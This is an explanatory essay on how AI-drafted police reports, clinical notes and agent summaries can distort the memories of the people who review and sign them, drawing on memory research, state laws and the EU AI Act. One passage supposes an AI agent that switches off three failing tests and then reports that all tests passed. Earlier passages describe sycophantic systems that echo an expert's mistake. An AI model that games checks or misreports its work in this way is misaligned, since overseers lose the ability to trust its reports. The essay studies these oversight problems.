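Sometimes the expert is wrong and should feel doubt, but the AI system repeats the error. Suppose the doctor wrongly remembers prescribing solifenacin and asks a chatbot to draft a letter about it. If the chatbot has no record of the visit, it will probably write a fluent letter stating that she prescribed the drug. When she reads the letter, her own error will seem to come from another source.

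In *Hallucinating with AI* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people who routinely think and remember with the help of an AI system can come to "hallucinate with" it. The system may introduce an error, or it may affirm and elaborate on a false belief the person already had. Her main examples are delusions, and her paper is a philosophical argument, not an experiment on memory. But an ordinary mistake about a prescription could grow in the same way as each new draft adds detail to it.

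Radiology provides some evidence that an AI system can change experts' confidence without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training read mammograms, saw an AI system's output and could then revise their answers. When they changed their classification, their reasons included that the system had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the system more than their own first judgement. The researchers call this possible passive reassurance. It would be harmless when the first judgement was right but would make a wrong one harder to correct.

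An AI system's agreement should reassure an expert more if the system reached its answer independently. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a system is right 80% of the time. If the system answers independently, without seeing the expert's answer, the two will agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on the wrong one 2% of the time, so the expert is right about 97% of the time when they agree. If the system simply repeats the expert's answer, they always agree, which may make the expert more confident even though the expert is still right only 90% of the time.

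A partly sycophantic system causes a less obvious problem. Suppose it repeats the expert's view half the time and otherwise answers independently. When it disagrees, the expert is still right 69% of the time, the same as with the independent system, so its disagreements deserve just as much attention. But it disagrees with only 40% of the expert's mistakes, while the independent system would disagree with 80%. An expert who judged the system by how often its disagreements were correct would not notice how many mistakes it had missed.

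## Can an expert's memory serve as a check on AI text?

Police departments and hospitals that use AI to draft documents rely on a person to approve the text, usually someone who was present for the events it describes. The officer who made the arrest signs the police report, and the doctor who saw the patient signs the note. They could compare the draft with a record, such as a recording or a prescription, but they often rely on memory-based review, which means reading the draft and asking themselves whether it matches what they remember.

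No known experiment has had officers or doctors look for planted errors in AI drafts about their own work. The existing evidence covers parts of the problem. In one study, police supervisors rated AI-written reports. Another tested how well laypeople remembered what a chatbot had contributed to their work. Other experiments, without AI, tested whether people notice changes to their own statements.

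### From the camera to the signature

Draft One is the most popular program for writing police reports in the United States, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Its maker, Axon, is also the country's largest supplier of body cameras. Stanley (2026) explains in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that such programs use the audio from an officer's camera to write a first draft, which the officer then edits and signs. Axon says this halves report-writing time, according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026).

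Suppose an officer questions a man outside a shop at night. The man says he is waiting for his brother. His hand moves towards his waistband, and the officer shouts "Hands where I can see them!" and grabs his arm. The audio captures the answer and the shout but not the movement. From the shout, a language model might infer that the man "reached into his waistband". SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) uses the same example to show how much one preposition can matter. Reaching *towards* a waistband is ambiguous, but a man who reaches *into* it may be going for a gun, which could justify a search or a shooting.

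The table shows what the officer could use to check four details in the draft.

| Detail | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| What the man said | Audio, if it is clear |
| Where his hand went | Video, if the hand was in view |
| Whether he smelled of alcohol | None |
| What the officer thought he was reaching for | None |

The officer's memory is the only check on the last two details. The police chief of Evanston, Wyoming, whose department is testing a rival program, similarly said that a camera can't smell gunpowder or a driver's breath, and concluded that a person has to verify everything. But if the officer signs without opening the recording, memory is also the only check on the first two details.

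The officer's memory of the hand may also be wrong before the draft arrives. An officer who wrongly remembers a drawn gun, as some officers did after the simulated hostage-taking, would find nothing odd in a draft that said "reached into his waistband".

Obvious errors are easier to catch. In Heber City, Utah, an AI program picked up *The Princess and the Frog* in the background and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. The department kept using AI and added more review. That should keep errors this obvious from reaching a prosecutor, but reviewers might still miss a wrong preposition.

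After the officer signs, a supervisor usually approves the report. In May 2026 the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues published a study, described by SmarterArticles, of 92 supervisors who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The supervisors rated 80 police reports without knowing that officers had written 20 of them with Draft One. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But when asked to identify the AI-assisted reports, they did no better than chance.

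Experienced reviewers can evidently sense that a report is weak without knowing why. But their ratings don't measure the number of errors, and the AI-assisted reports were also wordier and harder to read, which may have lowered their scores. A supervisor who was not at the scene can notice a gap or a contradiction, but can't use memory to check details such as where the man's hand went.

Omissions may be harder to notice than false details, because the draft contains nothing for the officer to reject. Stanley points out that companies selling AI report-writing software often sell other police technology, so they have an interest in keeping that technology's failures out of reports. He presents this as a risk and doesn't claim that any company has done it. If one did, the same kind of detail would be missing from many reports, and each officer would see only a few of them.

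### What US states require

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote wholly or partly. Officers must also certify that they checked the report for accuracy, as EFF explained while the bill was before the state senate.

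California became the second state in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press, and its law took effect on 1 January 2026. It goes further than disclosure. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, list its main requirements:

- The report must name the AI program and disclose its use.
- The officer must review the report and sign it to verify that the facts are true and correct.
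- The agency must keep the first AI draft.
- The agency must also keep an audit trail showing who used the program and which footage or audio it drew on.

The disclosure must read, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and the draft does not count as the officer's statement, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law applies when a program drafts the narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it doesn't cover every use of AI.

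Other states leave the matter to police departments and prosecutors. In August 2026, no Wyoming law required police to disclose AI use in a report or to keep the original draft, although departments in three cities there were testing AI report-writing programs. In Washington state, King County's prosecutors barred police from using AI to write reports. Grigg (2026) reported in November, in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, that Arizona's Maricopa County Attorney's Office had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives.

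Disclosing that AI wrote the draft is unlikely to protect the officer's own memory. The officer already knows this, and in the traffic-sign experiment people who knew that AI was the source were just as likely to accept the wrong sign. The label is more useful to a defence lawyer, who learns from it that there is a draft to request.

California's rule on drafts lets that lawyer see what the officer changed. If the draft has "into" and the signed report has "towards", the officer evidently noticed the difference. If both have "into", the officer may have remembered it that way, come to believe it while reading, or skipped the sentence. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* defines the first draft as the one "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The law therefore preserves the program's first account of the event but doesn't create a record of what the officer remembered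 before reading it.

California Assembly staff recognised part of this problem in their analysis of the bill, warning that officers who rely too much on AI may review its reports less critically.

### Notes that doctors sign

An AI medical note follows much the same path from recording to signature. Taylor and colleagues found significant errors in about 5% of real notes. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would get about one with a significant error.

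We know less about how carefully doctors review these notes. Physicians in the same study left 15% of notes unedited, but they may still have read them. An edit also doesn't prove that the doctor checked the facts, because a doctor may tidy the wording of one paragraph and skim the next. To measure this, researchers would have to know which errors were in each draft and count how many the doctor removed.

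Doctors have more records to check against than police officers do, at least for what they ordered. They could catch the solifenacin error by checking the prescription, and the invented blood test by finding that the laboratory had no request for it. But these records don't cover what the patient said, such as a mention of dizziness that the note records as no dizziness. Unless the clinic has kept the recording, only the doctor and the patient can catch that error, and they would have to do it from memory.

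### Forgetting what the AI contributed

An officer who testifies months later may have to say which parts of a report came from memory and which from the program. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), laypeople found a simpler version of this task difficult. The 184 participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations of working with and without it.

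About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea was their own and whether they had written the sentence themselves. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often they were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
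|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and usually claimed the idea as their own.

People's confidence did little to warn them that they were misremembering where an idea came from. It averaged 85 out of 100 when they had worked without AI and 80 when they had written about a chatbot's idea, while their accuracy fell by almost 55 points. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, people who felt surer were no more likely to be right about where the idea came from.

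Some of these errors may be bad inferences rather than lost memories. Participants saw only the sentences in the test, not the short ideas behind them, and 58% said that writing style could help them decide. Someone who recognised their own style could easily have assumed that the idea was theirs too. An officer might make the same inference about a sentence they had reworded, so editing a draft could make its contents harder to trace.

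The experiment shows that people lose track of an AI system's contribution within a week, even when they took part in the work. It doesn't show that they mistake an AI system's sentences for things they saw, because the chatbot's ideas weren't false and the participants hadn't witnessed anything.

### Changes to a person's own statement

Police reports and medical notes describe what the signer saw, said and chose. People often miss errors even about their own choices, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In one experiment, shoppers tasted two jams, chose one and then tasted what they thought was their choice again. The researchers had secretly switched the jams, and two thirds of the shoppers didn't notice.

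Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, review such studies, including two of their own experiments from 2016. None of this work involved AI or selected participants for their expertise. In the first 2016 experiment, 186 people, according to Scientific American, watched a slideshow in which someone stole a woman's wallet, then answered questions about details such as the colour of the thief's jacket.

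Each question had 15 possible answers along a scale. Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* describes how the researchers later showed participants a report of their own answers with some moved four places. Someone who had chosen one shade of blue might see another. When participants answered the questions again, their answers shifted towards the altered report.

In the second experiment, people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. The researchers then showed some of them a different face, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain the choice. More than half didn't notice the switch. When they saw the six photographs again, 54% of those who had missed the switch changed their answer, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Most people who changed their answer picked the face the researchers had shown them.

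These figures suggest that noticing an error protects people from its later effects, but the researchers couldn't control who noticed. People with a clear memory of the thief were probably more likely to spot the wrong face and more likely to pick the same man twice, so the switch may explain only part of the difference between 54% and 13%.

Delay seems to make changes harder to notice. In another study that Cochran and colleagues describe, people answered questions about their own misconduct, and the researchers altered some answers to make them look worse. For example, an answer that someone had "never" shoplifted might become "sometimes". People missed about 15% of the changes when reviewing their answers in the same session and 36% a week later. They missed far fewer than the shoppers did, perhaps because the changes incriminated them. An officer would probably notice more readily if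 a draft accused them of misconduct than if it exaggerated what a suspect did.

A murder case in Oregon shows how a witness can mistake an inaccurate statement for her own account. Sheryl Hilde survived a shooting in 2003 that killed her husband. While she was in hospital, medicated and unable to speak, police asked her leading questions, and her responses identified a man she had seen earlier at the campsite. Weeks later she had no memory of the interview. After reviewing her responses, she came to believe that he was the killer, and at the trial she said she "always knew it was him". The court convicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014 after an appeal. One case can't prove what changed her memory, and few witnesses are so badly hurt. Still, the record she reviewed appeared to be her own account when it mainly reflected the questions police had asked.

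AI drafts are also written in the voice of the person who will sign them, so a doctor reads "I prescribed solifenacin" as her own statement. Like the shoppers, she made a choice herself when she prescribed a drug on Monday. That may help her remember the drug, but these experiments give little reason to think it will always keep her from being misled by a note that lists a different one.

### How contamination weakens review

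Reading a draft can distort the memory a reviewer uses to check it, so an error they miss on the first reading may later match what they remember.

Suppose a draft contains 10 errors. A reviewer whose memory is unaffected catches 80% of them, and one misled by the draft catches 45%. These percentages are illustrative. They are close to the shares of people in the traffic-sign experiment who chose the correct sign after an accurate summary and after a misleading one, but nobody has measured what share of errors people catch when correcting a draft.

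If a reviewer catches a share *p* of 10 errors, 10 × (1 − *p*) remain. The unaffected reviewer misses 2 errors and the misled one misses 5.5.

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors that the first one missed. If the second also catches 45%, and the errors they miss are independent of those the first missed, about 3 of the 10 errors remain (10 × 0.55 × 0.55). If the draft has misled both reviewers about the same details, the second catches nothing new and 5.5 remain.

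Real reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose five of the errors are easy to spot and five are plausible. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the plausible ones, which again averages 45%. After two reviewers, 0.2 easy errors and about 4 plausible ones remain on average.

| Review of a draft with 10 errors (illustrative) | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One unaffected reviewer | 2 |
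| One misled reviewer | 5.5 |
| Two misled reviewers, independent mistakes | 3 |
| Two misled reviewers, same errors hard for both | 4.25 |
| Two misled reviewers, identical mistakes | 5.5 |

In the fourth row, nearly all the remaining errors are plausible ones, such as "into" instead of "towards". Adding reviewers of the same kind would mostly remove errors that were already easy to find. Their agreement might also look like corroboration. For example, if two officers read the same draft and then both testify that the man reached into his waistband, they sound like separate witnesses even though the program may have been the source of that detail for both.

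A single reviewer who reads the draft twice has a similar problem. The second reading can catch an error in a sentence they skimmed the first time, but it is much less likely to catch a false detail they read carefully and accepted.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. The person who sets the task usually gets a summary at the end. On a long task, that person may not have watched any of the steps, so they would have no memory of the work that the summary could distort.

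Suppose an engineer asks an agent to update a company's billing software overnight. In the morning she reads in the agent's summary that it changed 40 files and that all the tests passed, but the agent had switched off three tests that kept failing. On Friday a colleague asks whether the update passed its tests, and she says yes. She remembers the summary correctly, but if she has forgotten where the claim came from, she may sound as if she saw the test results herself.

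Her expertise can still help. If she knows that one of those tests fails after almost every update, she may find a perfect result suspicious. But this relies on her knowledge of facts, not on memory of what the agent did, and it won't help her catch a false statement that sounds normal.

No known experiment has tested how well supervisors remember the work of AI agents. Zindulka and colleagues offer a weak hint that people remember less when they hand over more of the work. Their participants recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone, but 88% of those for which a chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. The tasks took only a few minutes and participants chose or copied every answer themselves, whereas someone who delegates a night's work does much less.

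An AI agent's work is in one way easier to review than a police officer's or a doctor's, because software can record every command and file change. A complete record may therefore exist even when nobody remembers the work. But the log of a long task can run to thousands of lines, and a busy supervisor may ask another AI system to summarise it. If that system relies on the first agent's description of its work, its summary may repeat any false claims in that description and seem to confirm them.

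### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as law enforcement, employment and education, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

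- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review explains that the later date covers uses listed in the Act, including those in law enforcement. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

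If a high-risk system was in use before the relevant date, the rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The programs in this section may not count as high-risk. The Act lists particular law-enforcement uses, and drafting a report is not obviously one of them. Under the 2026 regulation, a system whose only purpose is user assistance, convenience or efficiency also does not serve a safety function. A scribe sold purely to save typing might therefore fall outside the category, even though a doctor could later act on an error in its note.

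Where Article 14 does apply, awareness of over-reliance is reasonable to require, but it is weak protection against a false memory. A doctor can know about over-reliance and still misremember choosing solifenacin, because she feels she is remembering rather than trusting a computer. In the traffic-sign experiment, people who distrusted AI were no better protected than others.

The ability to override a system is similarly limited, because an overseer will use it only if they think the output is wrong. Article 14 does not explicitly require that overseers be able to compare the output with the original recording or document. A regulator could infer this duty from the requirement that oversight be effective. For AI drafts, being able to check the original would probably matter more than a warning about bias.

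Article 14 does require a second person in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation partly addresses the problem of shared mistakes, but both people could still make the same error if they look at the system's suggested match first. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

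### Unaided memory also fails

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that people made mistakes in reports and notes before language models existed. In the simulated hostage-taking, officers' written accounts were at least 92% accurate, which leaves up to 8 wrong details in every 100. If an AI draft of 100 details contained 10 errors and a misled officer caught 45% of them, the signed report would have 5.5 errors, fewer than the 8 the officer might have made alone.

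This is a fair reply to anyone who treats unaided memory as the standard of truth. An accurate draft can also remind an officer of something they would have left out. The comparison is again only illustrative, since it compares results from a stressful exercise with invented error rates. The result also depends entirely on how accurate the draft is. If the draft had 20 errors instead of 10, the misled officer would sign a report with 11.

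Counting errors also doesn't show whether a report conveys the officer's uncertainty. SmarterArticles argues that an unsure officer tends to write "I believe" or "it appeared that", which helps a jury decide how much weight to give the claim, while AI prose turns such hedges into plain assertions. The blog offers no measurements of this, but if it is right, a report written with AI could contain fewer errors and still make them harder for a court to find.

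The other reply is that nobody has to rely on memory when a record exists. Body cameras film many of the events that officers describe, prescriptions record what doctors ordered, and logs record what agents did. For details like these, having the right record helps a reviewer more than having a good memory.

However, records help only if someone checks them, and checking takes time, which the programs are meant to save. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and half an hour with AI. If the officer then watches the full 40-minute recording, the job takes 70 minutes instead of 60. Most officers would sensibly check only the passages that seem doubtful.

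Which passages seem doubtful then depends on what the officer remembers. If the draft says that the man put his hand into his waistband, an officer who remembers the hand stopping short has a reason to check the video. An officer who now remembers it going in has no such reason, even though the video might show otherwise. Video can't record whether the man smelled of alcohol, so if the draft falsely says he did and the officer accepts it, the error will probably stay in the report.

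## Which safeguards reduce the damage?

The doctor could read the draft note more suspiciously, check it against a record, or write down what she remembers before she opens it. Researchers have tested versions of all these safeguards, but mostly without AI and mostly on students. The three studies below that involved AI tested laypeople. Only the small trials of body cameras, with police officers and paramedics, tested domain experts on their own work.

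### Looking for errors and watching the footage

The study closest to the doctor's task is an experiment by Spearing and colleagues with an AI-generated police report. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, some participants read an accurate AI report of the incident, and others read one containing misinformation. They all then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The researchers tested actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage as safeguards.

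The misleading report made people's memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident. Both safeguards reduced this harm. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues call the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal abstract, but they report "partial protection" in a conference abstract from May, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Neither abstract gives a separate figure for each safeguard or indicates which worked better.

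A safeguard could undo most of the damage from a misleading report and still leave people making more mistakes than readers of an accurate one. For example, if a misleading report lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%, a safeguard might bring it back only to 75%. A doctor deciding whether one safeguard is enough should focus on the mistakes that remain.

Looking for errors therefore seems to help, though the traffic-sign experiment did not test this. Part of the benefit may come from the instruction, which tells readers that the report could be wrong. The benefit may also fade with repetition. Spearing and colleagues' participants checked only one report, while a doctor may have to check 20 notes a day, most of them without a serious error.

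Misinformation did the most harm to people who identified strongly with the police. They may have trusted the report more because they saw it as an officer's account, though the abstracts include no explanation. If so, police officers could be more vulnerable to misinformation than the average participant. But a person can identify with the police without knowing police work, and an officer would also have been at the scene, so the result may not apply to officers.

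Watching footage does not always undo the effect of a false report. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, studied people who watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. CREST's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news* describes an experiment of this kind in which the footage showed an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton. People who had seen the footage still often gave answers that matched the officer's false report. They may have watched with the report in mind, or trusted the officer's account over the footage.

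Footage can also lead people to delete true details. In Adams, Paterson and MacDougall's *Law and (rec)order* (2020), 97 students watched a theft in virtual reality while wearing a chest camera that captured a narrower view than their headsets showed. A week later, half wrote a statement. Half of each group then watched their own footage, while the others watched an unrelated video. Those who had already written a statement then amended it, and the rest wrote their first.

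Students who watched their footage gave more complete and accurate statements and removed errors from their first versions. But they also removed true details they had seen and the camera had missed. An officer who smelled alcohol on a driver might similarly leave the smell out of a statement because nothing in the video supports it.

### Warnings before and after the false information

Much more research has tested whether a warning protects people from misinformation, but none of it involved AI. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which the warning came after the misinformation, immediately before the memory test. The participants were students in 22 of the papers and children in the other three. The table shows the average accuracy of memory for the original event in the experiments that compared people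 with and without a warning.

| | Details without misinformation | Details with misinformation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 74.7% | 51.5% | 23.2 points |
| Warning | 71.4% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |

Warned people were still misled, but the effect of misinformation was only about a third of its usual size. Blank and Launay also compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer without misinformation by the odds with it. The ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one, so they report that warnings cut the effect to 43% of its size. That figure understates the benefit of warnings because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. The ratio's distance from 1 fell from 2.40 to 0.47, which is about 20% of its original size.

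Vague warnings seem to help, which matters because the doctor cannot know beforehand whether a note contains an error. Warnings that the account might contain mistakes were not significantly less effective than warnings that it definitely did, although there were too few studies to rule out a difference. In three papers the researchers explained why they had planted false details, and no significant misinformation effect remained. A hospital can't copy that exactly, but it could explain how a scribe can confuse two drug names.

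Recent research suggests that warnings can protect memory whether they come before or after misinformation. Jessica Karanian and colleagues found that both protected memory about equally well, according to Loftus and colleagues. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that warnings given beforehand also reduced errors when people took repeated memory tests, as witnesses in a criminal case effectively do. The largest summary of the field, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, also finds that warnings after misinformation reduce its effect. Researchers used to think that a warning had to come first. In a 1982 experiment, people read a report by a police cadet, and learning that the cadet was inexperienced helped only those who learned it before reading the report.

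A warning may not help if it comes long after the misinformation. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025) tested people who had answered questions about an event before they encountered misinformation about it, in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. A warning straight after the misleading account reduced their errors, but a warning 24 hours later did not. If this holds for medical notes, an alert that an AI scribe has been confusing drug names would help a doctor most while she still has the draft open.

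Warnings may also be less effective when misinformation is repeated. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which a warning after the event worked against misinformation that people had encountered once, but not several times. A 2022 study found that warnings could help in both cases.

Some researchers have tried to improve on a simple warning. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) reports that people given sensitization instructions were less easily misled. Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy, and they were less overconfident when they felt most certain. That would help the doctor decide which details to look up.

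### Why AI disclaimers do less

Labelling the summary as AI-written made no difference in the traffic-sign experiment, even though the warnings in Blank and Launay's review worked well. The label only named the source, while the warnings told people that a particular account might contain errors, just before they answered questions about it.

A disclaimer that mentions errors may not be enough either. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested how a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning. This is not the same as memory for an event, since readers had no earlier memory to protect. The article influenced people whether or not they knew that AI had written it, and a disclaimer like those on real AI platforms had no impact, according to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence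 of AI misinformation?*

The researchers also gave some people material designed to lower their trust in AI before they read the article. In a preprint of the study, which covers 1,223 people, the material lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the misinformation afterwards did work, but someone has to know what is wrong before they can correct it.

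Warnings can also make people less accurate about details that were correct, which matters more when errors are rare. In the table above, warnings raised accuracy by 11.8 points for details with misinformation and lowered it by 3.3 points for the rest. Suppose a doctor relies only on memory for 1,000 details in AI notes, 20 of them wrong. At those rates, a warning would prevent two mistakes about the 20 wrong details and cause 32 about the other 980. Warnings would improve her overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the details were wrong.

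This calculation may be too pessimistic. The drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance, and in many of the experiments the comparison details did not appear in the later account, whereas most details in an AI note are correct. Still, a warning works best together with a record, because a doctor who doubts a correct drug name can look it up in a few seconds instead of "correcting" it from memory and adding an error to the note.

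### Recalling the event before reading the draft

The doctor could also write down what she remembers before she sees the AI's version. However, *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009), which did not involve AI, found that an early memory test made witnesses more suggestible. Psychologists had expected the test to protect them, because recalling something usually strengthens memory for it.

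In one study, 36 students watched an episode of the TV series *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about details, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant. The other half played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone heard an eight-minute recap that got eight of the details wrong. For example, it replaced the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag. On the final test, the students who had answered the early questions were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details. The increase was about the same among 60 older adults. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

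A further experiment with 48 students helps to explain this. This time, the final test asked for everything that came to mind, right or wrong, so a student could write both "syringe" and "chloroform rag". The early test raised reports of the false version by 21 percentage points but barely changed recall of the true version (54% compared with 52%). The early test therefore seems to have helped students learn the false details, perhaps by drawing their attention to those parts of the recap.

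The researchers also suggest that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt. Students who took the early test recalled the true version 9 points less often when the recap contradicted it than when the recap omitted it. Students who skipped the early test showed no such drop. But the early test also raised recall by 13 points for details the recap omitted, so the misleading recap may have cancelled this benefit without making the original memory worse than it would have been with no early test.

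The harm depends partly on how soon the final test comes. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) used the same series and a written recap. When the final test followed immediately, students who had taken an early test gave the false answer to 34% of the questions about misleading details, while students who had not taken one gave it to 23%. When the final test came 48 hours after the recap, the early test made people less susceptible. The researchers suggest that the false details come to mind very easily at first, and that the benefit of having recalled the event appears once this has worn off.

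The doctor decides whether to sign as soon as she has read the note, and at that point early recall could make her more likely to accept the note's version. The same recall could help her later, if the pharmacist calls on Thursday.

Paying attention to a misleading detail can also make people more likely to report it. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who had taken a test spent longer reading the misleading sentences. When they had to do a second task while reading, the test no longer made them more likely to report misinformation. In their own first experiment, Thomas and colleagues printed the key details in red and underlined them for a third group, which had taken no early test. This group gave the false answer 33% of the time, about as often as the group with the early test. An AI scribe that highlights drug names to help doctors check them might therefore make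 a wrong name more memorable. But the students had no reason to think the red print marked possible errors, whereas a doctor would if the software told her to check the highlighted words.

### Free accounts and structured forms

The early tests in these experiments asked about the same details that the recap later changed. A witness who describes an event freely may not mention those details, so Chan, Thomas and Bulevich suspected that free recall would be less likely to backfire.

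Police researchers have developed a form for this purpose, the Self-Administered Interview. Witnesses follow its instructions to picture the scene, report everything without guessing, describe the people involved and sketch the location. In several earlier experiments, people who filled in the form soon after an event later reported fewer false details than people who had not recalled the event.

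Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, did not find this protection. They showed 141 psychology students a three-minute film of two men tricking their way into an elderly couple's home. Some then completed the form, some wrote a free account and some did neither. One or two weeks later, they all read a news article with eight errors, such as a silver Ford in place of a silver Peugeot, and answered multiple-choice questions. Neither kind of early account made them less likely to choose the false details.

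The results may conflict partly because the final tests differed. Most of the earlier experiments used open questions, so people who had accepted a false detail could still leave it out of their answers. Multiple-choice questions put the false detail in front of them. Reading an AI draft is closer to answering a multiple-choice question, because the wrong drug is already on the page.

Other reviews also suggest that early recall is not a dependable way to protect memory from a false note. *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis, notes that many studies of the effect have produced mixed or null results. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found that a test after the event made no significant difference overall. That average could hide harm in some conditions and benefit in others, as the two experiments with different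 delays suggest.

### A first account as a record

An early written account is still useful however the doctor's memory later changes, because she can check the draft against it. If she writes "dizzy since Friday" on Monday and the draft reads "no dizziness", she can see the conflict on Tuesday even if she now remembers the patient denying it. The experiments on early recall didn't test this benefit, because participants took the final test without seeing their earlier answers.

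Early recall may make false versions of the recalled details easier to learn, but an expert who has written those details down doesn't need to rely on her memory of them. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors, four of which concern details she wrote down. If her notes are right about 90% of those details, comparing them with the draft exposes 3.6 of the four errors on average. If reading the draft has misled her about the other six and she catches 45% of them, she finds another 2.7. About 3.7 errors remain, compared with 5.5 if she had relied on memory for all 10. These rates are illustrative, like those in the earlier example of misled reviewers.

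A first account also preserves evidence that neither an AI draft nor a recording contains. Adams and colleagues describe researchers who argue that an officer's testimony should be treated as independent evidence and collected before the officer sees the footage. The same argument applies to AI drafts. California's rule preserves the AI's first draft, and an account written beforehand would add a record of what the officer remembered.

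The account is useful for finding conflicts, but other evidence has to settle them because the account can be wrong. In the hostage exercise, some officers reported a pointed gun before anyone had suggested it to them. Adams and colleagues point out that accounts from before and after watching footage will inevitably differ. Officers may hesitate to write the first one if a lawyer could later present every difference as dishonesty.

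### A chatbot that asks open questions

An AI system could help people write this first account if it asked questions without suggesting answers. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 28 people from a university network. Participants watched a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a shop. Fifteen minutes later, they wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the default GPT-4, and the other 15 used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for example, this version might ask what colour it was, but not whether it was red.

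An hour later, both groups answered 50 factual questions about the video. The guided group averaged 24.20 correct answers and the default group 24.23, so the protocol did not improve accuracy. It may have helped people judge their own memories, though. In the guided group, those who felt they understood the incident more clearly also tended to score higher, with a correlation of .55. Zhou and colleagues found no such link in the default group, where people who felt clearer about the incident tended to rate GPT's output as more accurate.

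With only 15 people, a correlation of .55 is compatible with almost no relationship or a very strong one. The study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether either version of GPT helped or harmed memory. The researchers also didn't plant false details for the protocol to protect against.

Some people submitted a statement written entirely by GPT, while others wrote their own and asked GPT only to improve the structure or language. A statement written entirely by GPT would be a poor record of what the witness remembered, even if GPT had asked only neutral questions. A doctor who wants an independent first account should therefore write it herself and not let the scribe see it until the draft is finished.

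### A review procedure for the doctor's note

These findings suggest using memory to find possible errors and records to confirm or rule them out. The doctor doesn't have to write down everything. Her prescription already records the drug she chose, so her own list is most useful for important details that no other document will contain, such as symptoms the patient mentioned or what she found when she examined him.

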